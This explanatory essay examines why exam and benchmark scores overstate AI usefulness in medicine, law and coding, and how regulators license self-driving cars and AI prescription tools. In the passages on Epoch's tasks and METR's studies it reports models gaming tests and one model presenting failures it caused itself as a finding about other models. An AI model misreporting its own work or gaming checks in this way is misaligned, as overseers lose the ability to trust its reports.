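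A model's medical knowledge can help a patient only if the patient describes the problem well enough, the model responds correctly, and the patient picks out the right advice. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* reports that researchers found problems at every step. Participants often did not know which facts to give the model. The models gave very different answers to slightly different wordings of a question. Their replies also tended to mix good and bad suggestions, which participants struggled to tell apart.

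*LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (Nature Asia, 2026) reports that the researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. Participants often gave incomplete or wrong information, but the models also sometimes generated misleading or incorrect statements.

A calculation with two invented figures shows how these losses compound. Suppose people describe their symptoms well enough in 60% of cases and recognize the right answer in 60% of the cases where the model gives it. If the model is right 94.9% of the time when given a full description, people would identify the right condition in 0.6 × 0.949 × 0.6, or 34%, of cases. Raising the model's accuracy to 100% would add only two percentage points.

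A medical exam skips both of the steps that caused so much trouble in this example. The question writer has already chosen the symptoms that matter and described them in medical language, and the candidate marks one option, which nobody has to interpret. Each question also has one fixed wording, so a model can score well even if a slight change of wording would have changed its answer. People who hear that a chatbot has passed the exam may assume that it will also draw out the important facts as a doctor would, because every doctor they have met could do both.

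Developers sometimes try to fill this gap by having a second program play the patient. Bean and colleagues found that these simulated conversations did not predict the failures of real participants either, probably because the program has all the facts in a written scenario and reports them in an orderly way. Similarly, when language models imitate survey respondents, their answers are more consistent with each other than real people's are. A simulated patient may also read the whole reply and follow its reasoning, which a frightened person may not.

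Near-perfect exam scores gave false reassurance that these models would improve people's decisions. The trial does not show how often real patients are harmed, because its participants made decisions about invented illnesses and could not feel the symptoms they described. The models are also more than two years old. A newer model that asked the right follow-up questions might recover much of the lost information, but its exam score would not show whether it asks them, and scores already close to 100% leave little room to measure improvement.

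### Tasks taken from real medical records

The wording of exam questions causes problems even when no patient is involved, because it differs from the wording of doctors' notes, which are full of abbreviations, misspellings and half-sentences. *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 87 tasks built from real clinical text in nine languages. Of these, 68 use health records or case reports and 19 use online consultations between patients and doctors. The tasks include finding diseases and symptoms in a note, predicting a diagnosis, summarizing a record and assigning billing codes.

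The researchers tested 95 models. When given instructions but no worked examples, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average score, 44.8 out of 100. DeepSeek-R1, which had scored 92 on a set of USMLE questions, scored 44.2. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) attributes the 92 and the 44.8 to the same model, and concludes that even the best performer handled fewer than half of the tasks.

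The score averages several different kinds of measurement, so it does not support that conclusion. The best results were 87.6 for judging whether one clinical statement follows from another, 70.9 for sorting texts into categories, 34.7 for summaries and 9.9 for medical coding. A summary can lose points for wording that differs from the reference summary, even if it contains no medical error. The researchers also had no validated human score for comparison, so we don't know how a practising doctor would score on the same scale.

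Some of the gap between 92 and 44 also arises because instructions alone don't show models exactly what the task requires. When the prompt included five worked examples, 91 of the 95 models improved. DeepSeek-R1 rose to 51.4, and the older Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 43.8 to 55.5, the highest score in the study. Five examples can show a model which details to extract and how to write them down, but they cannot teach it much medicine. Medical coding stayed at around 15 even with examples, so format alone does not explain that weakness.

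BRIDGE also includes an English test of clinical reasoning and its Russian translation, and every model did worse on the translation. A hospital in Moscow would therefore learn less from a model's score on an American exam than a hospital in Boston would.

### Whether the better exam-taker is the better adviser

People use exam scores to claim that a higher-scoring AI model gives better medical advice than a lower-scoring one, or that a particular score, say 95%, guarantees a particular level of safety. If we use the prediction equation, outcome = a + b × score, to rank models, we need only know that *b* is positive among AI systems. To guarantee a level of safety, we need to know the values of both *a* and *b* for the people who will use the system and the way they will use it.

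The trial by Bean and colleagues is strong evidence against the claim that a model's exam score shows how safe its advice is. A relevant condition was named in 94.9% of cases when researchers pasted in the full scenario, but in under 34.5% when members of the public typed vague questions. The model's exam score is the same in both situations, so it can't correspond to a single level of safety.

There is better evidence for using exam scores to rank AI systems. In a June 2026 *Nature Medicine* paper, a team from NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin compared three general-purpose models with two tools sold to doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. According to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, the team used 500 exam-style questions and 500 items from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark that compares answers to health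 questions with what expert clinicians want to see. The team also collected 100 real questions that physicians had put to language models, and twelve clinicians graded the answers to these without knowing which system had produced them.

| System | Exam-style questions, % correct | HealthBench, out of 100 | Group on real questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | Upper |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88 | Upper |
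| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77 | Upper |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | Lower |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | Lower |

The three general models scored higher than the two specialized tools on the exam, and the clinicians also rated them higher. The clinicians graded safety as well as correctness, completeness and clarity, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. On the real questions, the specialized tools did about as well as the AI summary at the top of a Google search. An earlier version of the work, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), tested the previous generation of general models and also found them ahead.

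Five systems are too few to show that exam scores predict the quality of advice. Even if the two were unrelated, the same three systems would take the top three places in both rankings one time in ten. The exam was also a poor guide to how much the systems differed on HealthBench. Claude and OpenEvidence were three questions apart out of 500 on the exam, which could easily be due to chance, but more than 14 points apart on HealthBench.

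The companies behind the two tools rejected the findings. OpenEvidence asked *Nature Medicine* to retract the paper, alleging an undisclosed conflict of interest and "irredeemable methodological flaws", according to JMIR, a publisher of medical journals. A second study also complicates the ranking. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 149 physicians compare answers from OpenEvidence and three general models to 620 questions that physicians had sent to OpenEvidence. The graders judged answers to questions in their own specialty without knowing which tool had produced each answer. OpenEvidence came out ahead on all five qualities they judged, according to iatroX's *OpenEvidence vs ChatGPT and the Frontier Models*.

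The two studies used different questions, graders and model versions, so they do not directly contradict each other. Doctors probably ask OpenEvidence the kinds of questions it answers well, such as those that need a reference to a recent trial, so questions from its own users would probably favor it. An exam score can at best rank systems on some mix of questions, and a hospital needs to know how closely that mix resembles what its own staff ask.

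Training aimed at medical questions can also make exam scores rank models wrongly. On BRIDGE, a small Llama model that other developers had specialized for medicine scored 20.2, while the general version scored 29.0. Most of the medical models in the study scored lower than comparable general ones. Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to outdated base models and partly to training that relied heavily on medical question sets, which may have made the models worse at other tasks. If the specialized versions do better on exams, as that kind of training should ensure, choosing between a specialized and a general version by exam score would select the one that is worse at interpreting medical records.

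Both comparisons of clinical tools also concern questions from doctors, who know which facts to include and can spot a bad answer. They don't show whether models with higher exam scores serve patients better. In the trial with members of the public, people using any of the three models did no better than the control group, so choosing the model with the highest exam score would have helped them little.

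### Diagnosis when the system must ask for the facts

Microsoft's work on diagnosis is good evidence that language models can handle a case even when no one sets it out for them, which counts against one possible explanation for the low scores among the public. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* presents 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* as step-by-step encounters. The doctor or AI system gets a short summary and must then ask questions and order tests. A second program, the gatekeeper, holds the full case and reveals a finding only in answer to a specific request. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, directs a language model to act as a panel of physicians who propose diagnoses and choose the next question or test.

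EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of these difficult cases, in results Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. A version designed to save money on tests still scored 81% on the difficult cases. The physicians worked alone, whereas in a hospital they could have consulted specialists about such unusual patients.

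Dominic King, who runs Microsoft's health unit, said one reason for testing the system this way was that exams are a weak test. AI systems pass them easily, he told Reuters in KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, but "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." The gatekeeper makes a system find out the facts for itself, but it is still far more helpful than most patients because it can interpret medical questions and look up the answers in a complete record. The benchmark therefore shows that a system can work out what to ask, but not that a worried person will understand the question or remember when the pain began.

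A study published in *Science* in April 2026 tested an OpenAI reasoning model on real emergency cases from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Researchers graded the model's diagnoses at three points, from the patient's arrival to admission, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases and physicians in 55%. Because the cases were real, the result answers the complaint that AI systems succeed only on tidy textbook cases. But hospital staff had already questioned the patients and recorded what they learned, which participants in the trial by Bean and colleagues had to do for themselves.

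Early in an illness, the list of possible causes matters more than the final diagnosis, because it determines which dangerous causes someone rules out. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a study of 21 models on 29 standard cases, in which every model gave the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but the models did poorly at listing the possibilities. An exam question that asks for the most likely diagnosis gives credit only for the final answer, but someone who asks a chatbot about a new symptom at home is still at the early stage, with no test results.

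Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess plan a study in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO directly and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who independently evaluate the same patients. Real patients would replace the gatekeeper, so the study would show how accurate MAI-DxO remains when it relies on their descriptions. The researchers would also have to record what the patients did next to learn whether they understood the advice and acted on it.

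## Licences and credential checks

An exam is only one part of a professional licence. *The High Cost of Lowering the Bar* (Anderson and Muller, 2019) quotes the rule in Illinois, which admits people to practise law if they are at least 21, have good moral character and have passed exams in law and professional responsibility. Doctors must also practise under supervision before they qualify. Once lawyers and doctors are qualified, clients or patients can sue them for their mistakes, and the licensing body can end their careers.

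The parts of a licensing system support one another because they all concern the same person. The lawyer who signs the brief is the one who passed the exam and the one the judge can punish. This isn't true of software, since a company can run thousands of copies of a program and replace them all next month under the same name.

| Part of a licence | Why it works for a person | What happens with software |
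|---|---|---|
| Exam | Knowledge stays with the person who sat it | A program can sit the exam, but an update can change its answers |
| Supervised practice | A supervisor watches one trainee handle real cases | Supervisors can review every case, but only for the version in use at the time |
| Checked identity and record | One person has one history | The developer can give each version a number, but a new version has no history |
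| Personal liability | The holder pays for mistakes | The company or the user pays |
| Threat of losing the licence | The holder wants to keep working | Only the company has something to lose, but a ban can stop every copy at once |

### Bar exam scores and lawyers' misconduct

To practise law in most US states, graduates must pass the bar exam. Anderson and Muller collected the public records of 240,707 lawyers admitted in California between 1975 and 2016, of whom 2.7% had been disciplined. They did not have individual exam scores, so they estimated each lawyer's score from the typical admission-test results at that lawyer's law school. They modelled how the chance of discipline varied with the estimated score and with years in practice.

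California's passing score was 1440 out of 2000. In the model, a lawyer who barely reached it had an 8.8% chance of public discipline over a 35-year career. Someone with 1330, enough to pass in some other states, had a 19% chance. The average person who passed on the first attempt had a 3.7% chance.

Because these estimates describe schools more than people, Anderson and Muller also ran a check that needed no scores. Most people who pass the exam in July are first-time takers, while more than half of those who pass in February have failed before. The researchers used the months in which lawyers joined the bar to calculate a 35-year discipline rate of about 3.8% for people who passed first time and over 12% for people who had failed. A smaller study in Connecticut also linked failing the exam to later discipline, but the link was no longer statistically significant after controlling for law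 school rank and grades.

Patton (2017) objected in *144 is not the answer* that an earlier version of Anderson and Muller's work did not show that low scores cause misconduct, and Anderson and Muller concede the point. The objection has limited force when a state is choosing among human candidates. If people with low scores get into trouble more often for any lasting reason, admitting more of them will probably bring more trouble. The objection is much stronger when the candidate is a program, because the unknown reason may be something that only people have, such as money problems or a struggling small practice.

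Other critics doubt that a higher passing score protects clients at all. Public Citizen's *Does the bar exam protect the public or just punish would-be lawyers?* presents a study that compared states' passing scores with their disciplinary records from 2013 to 2018 and found no evidence that it does. This is evidence against a large effect, but the comparison is crude, because states may differ in how readily they punish lawyers, and Anderson and Muller found almost no discipline in the first ten years of practice.

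No AI model can have a comparable record, because developers replace models long before ten years have passed and state bars don't discipline models. As with the SAT, a model's score has to be checked against another criterion, such as errors in its legal work.

OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had scored in about the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam. The researcher Eric Martínez later showed that the comparison group included many people retaking the exam after failing it, and that GPT-4 ranked below the 69th percentile of a more typical group. Both figures are now out of date because newer models are far more capable, but one criticism from the time, reported by VentureBeat, still applies. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said that bar exams overemphasize knowledge of the subject and underemphasize practical skills that are hard to test on a computer.

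### Invented court citations

One of those practical skills is finding real cases that support an argument. Language models sometimes invent cases, and a bar exam would not reveal this because it doesn't ask candidates to search for cases and cite them. Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with material that AI systems invented, mostly false citations.

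By 23 November 2026, Charlotin had found 2,334 cases of hallucinations in legal filings, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). His database had 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. He attributes the fall largely to better models and tools, and he does not think there are many cases, all things considered.

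The counts for the latest quarters may still rise. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, recorded 2,184 cases in the database on 12 October. Charlotin added 150 in the next six weeks, more than the total for the fourth quarter, so some of them were probably older decisions.

Of Vaquill's 1,492 US entries, 885 involved invented material filed by people representing themselves and 587 involved material filed by lawyers. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) describes a UK collection of 100 confirmed or suspected entries, 64% from people representing themselves and 18% from lawyers. Lee cautions that these shares don't show which group makes errors more often. Lawyers might submit many more AI-assisted documents and have a lower error rate, or submit fewer and have a higher one.

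Nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepare with AI. Researchers have made partial estimates for people who represent themselves in US federal courts. Levy and Shah ran 1,600 complaints through AI-detection software, which flagged 3.5% of those from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18% from early 2026, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026). Cohen-Sasson (2026) used a different method in *The New Pro Se* and estimated that, in civil rights and certain other cases, 13.9% of complaints not written on standard forms showed signs of AI drafting. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* calls AI-detection software a suspect research method.

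If these estimates are roughly right, AI use grew while the number of recorded cases fell, which supports Charlotin's explanation. For example, if AI-assisted filings doubled while cases fell by a fifth, the rate of invented citations per AI-assisted filing would have dropped by 60%. But the database includes only decisions that discuss AI more than in passing, so the count could also fall because judges grew tired of writing about the problem, even if the rate stayed the same.

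The count also depends on how carefully people check documents before filing them, because courts never see the false cases that a lawyer deletes from a draft. A 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), measured the tools directly and found that AI legal research systems invented material at rates of 17% to 33%. Those systems are now old, and the database doesn't help in comparing current ones because courts did not identify the tool in 466 of the 587 US entries that involve lawyers.

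These cases show that licensed people do not reliably catch a machine's mistakes. Each of the 587 entries involved a lawyer who had passed an exam and could lose the right to practise, yet the invented material still reached a judge. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn analysed 114 earlier US cases and found that 90% of the firms were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. She suggests that heavy workloads and a lack of support make it harder for such lawyers to check everything. One family-court attorney appeared in four cases within 30 days.

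The penalties also fall on the user. In June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months, but such an order doesn't stop other lawyers from using the software. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America is trying to hold a developer responsible. It has sued OpenAI for, among other things, practising law without a licence, after a woman who had taken legal advice from ChatGPT brought what the insurer calls frivolous actions against the company. OpenAI told NPR that the complaint "lacks any merit whatsoever" (*Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system*, 2026).

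### Google's driving test in Nevada

Regulators have gone further with cars by testing and licensing the machine itself. On 1 May 2012 two officials from Nevada's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) rode through Las Vegas in the back of a Toyota Prius driven by Google's software. Harris obtained the driving log and emails about the test under freedom of information law for *How Google's Autonomous Car Passed the First U.S. State Self-Driving Test*.

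Google had mapped the area beforehand and chosen the 22-kilometre route, which the DMV accepted. Chris Urmson, who later led Google's self-driving car project, sat in the driver's seat. The car stopped for pedestrians, merged smoothly onto a freeway and gave way to a weaving bicycle. One examiner thought the car was perhaps too cautious at some traffic lights.

Google's engineers had to take control twice. Where construction partly blocked the road, the car switched back and forth between automatic and manual modes and then braked to a halt, so Urmson took over. An examiner also recorded that the car needed help with some turns, but didn't say what had gone wrong.

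The test route had no roundabouts, and Google had told Nevada that its cars did not operate in snow, ice or dense fog. Bruce Breslow, the head of the state's DMV and one of the examiners, wrote to colleagues that they couldn't fail an applicant on a roundabout if the applicant said its vehicle couldn't yet handle one. After a second demonstration in Carson City, Nevada issued Google the country's first licence to test self-driving cars. Officials said the demonstrations showed the car was as safe as a human, or perhaps safer, according to the Associated Press' *Nevada Approves License For Google to Test Self-Driving Cars on Public Streets*.

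A short drive could not show that. Under a statistical rule of thumb, a car that has driven *n* kilometres without a crash could still have a true crash rate as high as about 3/*n* per kilometre, at 95% confidence. A crash-free drive of 22 kilometres therefore rules out only cars that crash more often than about once every seven kilometres.

An examiner can reasonably pass a human learner after a short drive because the learner has practised on other roads, sees and understands the world as other drivers do, and will probably slow down at an unfamiliar junction. A program that handles four-way stops perfectly may be unable to handle a roundabout. The Nevada test was still a reasonable basis for authorizing further testing, but it did not support a comparison with human drivers.

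### California's staged permits

California now requires much more evidence. Under rules adopted on 28 April and set out in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to offer a commercial service. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The manufacturer must also prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle's hardware, software and operations are safe.

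The mileage is too small to establish safety by itself. By the same rule of thumb, 50,000 miles without a crash would be consistent with one crash every 16,700 miles, or about one every 17 months for someone who drives 12,000 miles a year. The miles are more useful for revealing common faults, such as the trouble with construction work in Las Vegas. For rarer dangers, the manufacturer has to explain in its safety case why they are under control, so the value of this check depends heavily on how well the state can find weak points in that explanation.

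After receiving a permit, companies must also report system failures, immobilized vehicles and hard braking, and police can send them notices of moving violations. The DMV can limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or operation in certain weather, so it can respond to a fault without shutting down the service. A limit on speed or weather applies to every car in the fleet, which suits software faults because the cars are likely to share them.

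### Proposals to license AI as a medical practitioner

Some US politicians and policy groups want AI systems to hold a status closer to a doctor's. In January 2025, Republican congressman David Schweikert introduced a federal bill that would let AI qualify as a practitioner able to prescribe drugs if the state authorized it and the Food and Drug Administration approved it, according to ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025).

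The Cicero Institute, a policy group, has written a more detailed bill for state legislatures. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) explains that the bill would license companies to provide clinical services through AI, including diagnosis and prescribing with no human supervising each case. A new system would get a provisional licence for two years and a full one once it performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider." Earlier versions of the bill failed to pass in Idaho and Iowa in 2026.

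The provisional period resembles a doctor's supervised training, and it would produce data on outcomes, which exam scores don't provide. But if the state took more than 90 days to decide on an application, the company would get its provisional licence automatically once it swore that it met the requirements. A slow or understaffed agency could license systems that nobody outside the company had examined.

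*Who can be licensed as a physician?* sets out the American Medical Association's policy that AI cannot hold a physician's licence. Joshua Sharfstein, a former senior FDA official, also opposes treating AI agents as clinicians. In an article summarized in Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026), he argues that an agent is still "a technology product sold for profit" and can affect more people in a day than any licensed clinician. He wants independent checks on companies' claims and close attention to the conditions of use. An agent that adjusts blood pressure drugs on a physician's recommendation may deserve more trust than the same agent would if anyone could use it without a doctor.

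### Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals

In a scheme running since January 2026, Utah has agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against a company called Doctronic as long as the company keeps to a contract with safety and privacy protections (*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, 2026). The agreement is not a licence. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene (Associated Press, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026).

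Patients answer a few questions and pay $4 to renew a drug a doctor has already prescribed. The list of about 190 drugs includes treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, but no injections. Doctronic's physicians check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any prescription goes out and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). After that, the system works alone unless its own rules require it to call a clinician. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the later checks differently, as a review of 10% of cases followed by random sampling.

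The same article gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. One or the other approved the renewal in 97% of cases, the figure Doctronic quotes in public.

The 91% is a fairer measure of agreement because a second physician reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned, which could only raise the total. A second physician might also have objected to some of the renewals that the first had approved. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review.

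In the other 28% of cases, the AI declined to renew the prescription. Physicians thought 31% of these decisions were too cautious, and therefore false alarms.

Doctronic also says that there have been no adverse events. Figures obtained by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and cited by Nonalgorithmic show that it received 2,317 requests from January to September, and that the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. Even 600 renewals without harm would be consistent with a true harm rate of one in 200. Tanner (2026), in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, reports that the pilot was still in its first phase in November, with a licensed practitioner authorizing every request. The results so far therefore can't show how safe the AI would be without that check.

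In April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board called on the state to suspend the program, saying it had learned of the partnership only after the launch. The board argued that renewing a prescription requires a fresh clinical assessment. A patient's blood tests may have changed, for example, and members of the public in the trial often left out important facts. State officials replied that they vet each company's safety plan, and they later set up a working group with the board. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to patients' health records, taking into account how much information doctors normally have when they renew prescriptions.

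By October, Utah had expanded its experiments to include pilots with three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two large health systems had signed on, according to Bruce's *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026). TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) reports that a one-year program will let AI examine patients with mild to moderate acne and prescribe for them without direct human oversight.

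### Supervised stages and updates

The best argument for licensing AI is that it lets regulators collect evidence from real use while limiting the damage. They can require a doctor or safety driver to check everything a system does at first, then allow it more freedom as its record grows. They can also withdraw permission, and a ban on faulty software stops every copy at once, whereas suspending a careless doctor stops only that doctor. Sharfstein objects mainly to the law treating a program as a practitioner, which none of this requires. California already uses stages and restrictions while holding the manufacturer responsible.

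Regulators would still have to decide what record is good enough. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, asked in Tanner's article whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be enough for an algorithm that detects sepsis, and said that nobody knows. The answer depends on the type of error, since a missed case of sepsis can kill, while a false alarm may lead only to a blood test.

Updates are a harder problem. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals now that its physicians have judged some refusals too cautious. This may well improve the service, but the physicians' 91% agreement applies to the more cautious version, and the renewals that a retuned system newly approves are the borderline cases. Unless a change like this sends the system back to full review for the affected drugs, the retuned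 system could reach the unsupervised stage based on the earlier version's results.

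## Code that passes its tests and code that is fit to use

Programmers check updates with automated tests, short programs that run the main code and verify its results. A test for a calendar app might have the app calculate the day after 28 February 2028 and verify that the answer is 29 February. If an update breaks the calculation, the test fails before any user sees the mistake.

In open-source projects, where anyone can read the code and propose changes, maintainers decide which changes to accept. Besides passing tests, they want code that others can understand, documentation, and new tests for new behavior. Someone who can fix a difficult bug has usually learned to provide these as well, so when a person's code passes its tests, a reviewer can reasonably expect the rest of the work to be fairly good. An AI agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs by itself, may pass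 the same tests without having learned the same habits.

### How SWE-bench turns tests into a score

SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, contains 500 issues (reports of bugs or missing features) from 12 open-source projects. For each issue, a human programmer wrote a patch, or set of code changes, that the project's maintainers merged.

According to the research group Epoch AI, the benchmark gives a model the issue and the code as it stood before the human fix, and the model writes its own patch. A program then applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. The "fail-to-pass" tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the patch solves the problem. The "pass-to-pass" tests passed both before and after, so they check whether the patch has broken something else. Nobody reads the code, and the model's score is the percentage of issues for which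 its patch passes both sets.

The tests can reject good patches and pass bad ones. OpenAI points out that programmers write tests like these to check one specific change, so the tests can reject a different patch that works equally well. Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks have flaws. A bad patch can pass if its faults are in something the tests don't check.

### What maintainers would accept

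METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares the benchmark's test results with maintainers' judgments. A PR, or pull request, is a patch submitted for review. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, had four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) review 296 patches, most of which had passed the tests. The patches were written by OpenAI's GPT-5 and four versions of Anthropic's Claude, all released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

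The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, where they normally review code, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each one. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave a reason. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favored the agents. The maintainers couldn't run their usual automated checks on such old versions of the code, so METR told them the patches had passed a set of tests.

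METR also included 47 of the original human patches, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them, even though their projects had already merged them all. To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score would be 50%.

The maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark's after the adjustment and 35 points below without it. These gaps imply that about 58% of the models' patches passed the tests but that maintainers would have merged only about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. This means they would have merged roughly 39% of the AI patches that passed, compared with 68% of the human ones.

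The 68% is uncertain because it is based on only 47 human patches, and METR's error margins don't include that uncertainty. The true figure could plausibly be as low as 55%, but even then the adjusted gap would be about 16 points.

Comparing 39% with 68% is also unfair to the agents because they had one attempt and no feedback, while the human patches had already satisfied a maintainer, in many cases after rounds of comments. A reviewer might have recognized some of the human patches. People's first drafts that passed the tests might score below 68% too, so the study doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the code being written by a machine. METR thinks better instructions would probably fix many of the faults in the agents' patches.

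The maintainers gave three main kinds of reason for rejecting patches that had passed:

- The code was poor in quality, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's standards.
- The patch broke other code in the project.
- The patch didn't properly fix the problem, or it had bugs of its own.

To check whether the maintainers were just being fussy about quality, METR counted a patch as a success if a maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human patches met this easier standard, but the models' scores were still only about half their scores on the tests.

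Failing the tests was a much more reliable sign. The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. METR didn't choose these patches at random, so the true rate could differ. Even so, a developer can probably discard a patch that fails, but someone still needs to read one that passes.

### What a pass reveals about the rest of the work

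An earlier study, METR's *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), shows more directly why a pass was such weak evidence. METR gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the hidden, human-written tests in 38% of attempts, with a margin of error of 19 points.

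METR's staff, who were not maintainers of these projects, then reviewed 15 of the patches. They judged that none was ready to merge, not even the four that had passed the tests. They did not review human patches in the same way.

| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few new tests | 91% | 100% |
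| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Errors in formatting or similar checks | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Patches that passed were much more likely to do what the task required, but they had nearly as many other problems as the ones that failed. Four patches are far too few to measure these rates well. Still, we would expect this pattern if the agent's ability to solve the problem were not linked to a habit of finishing the job properly, as it tends to be in experienced programmers.

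Training may be one reason, because developers partly reward models for answers that a program can check automatically. METR suggests that this could make models better at tasks with automatic checks than at other tasks, and documentation and readability are hard to check automatically. Models can also learn to game the tests, but METR looked for this and excluded attempts in which the agent had found the human solution online.

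The passing patches still had some value. METR's staff roughly estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to fix each one, around a third of the time the original tasks had taken. Both projects are also large and have high standards, and the same code might have been good enough for a script needed for only one afternoon.

### Equal benchmark scores and unequal work

Benchmarks that score code by tests may rank models wrongly as well as overstate how useful they are, because some models' passing code may need more repair than others'. METR's 2026 results give some evidence of this. METR estimated the length of task, measured in the time a person would need, at which each model succeeds half the time. GPT-5's estimate was higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's when success meant passing the tests (39 minutes against 31), but lower when the maintainers judged the code (2 minutes against 6).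 These estimates are shaky because few of the tasks were that short or that long, but they are consistent with METR's finding that GPT-5 wrote lower-quality code than the Claude models.

Epoch AI has found a similar mismatch in newer models. Its *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on it (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is roughly level. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested these two models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, and none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

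Epoch had run a round of the same project in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief*, describe its 11 tasks, which covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers and experiment design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt per task. A model's score was the share of grading-list items its work satisfied.

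In that round the previous versions, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, tied at 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, caution that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work from an employee, so 65% doesn't mean two-thirds of the job is done. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a tight limit on the length of other models' output that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. An automated test that checked whether the experiment ran and produced a report might well have passed this experiment.

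A tie on a broad index can also hide differences between skills. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee used an earlier version of Epoch's scores, which put GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind on software engineering. An employer might therefore predict performance better with benchmarks closer to the job. Most of Epoch's tasks were not coding, though, and the leading models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis. The gap is probably wider for work that depends on judgment.

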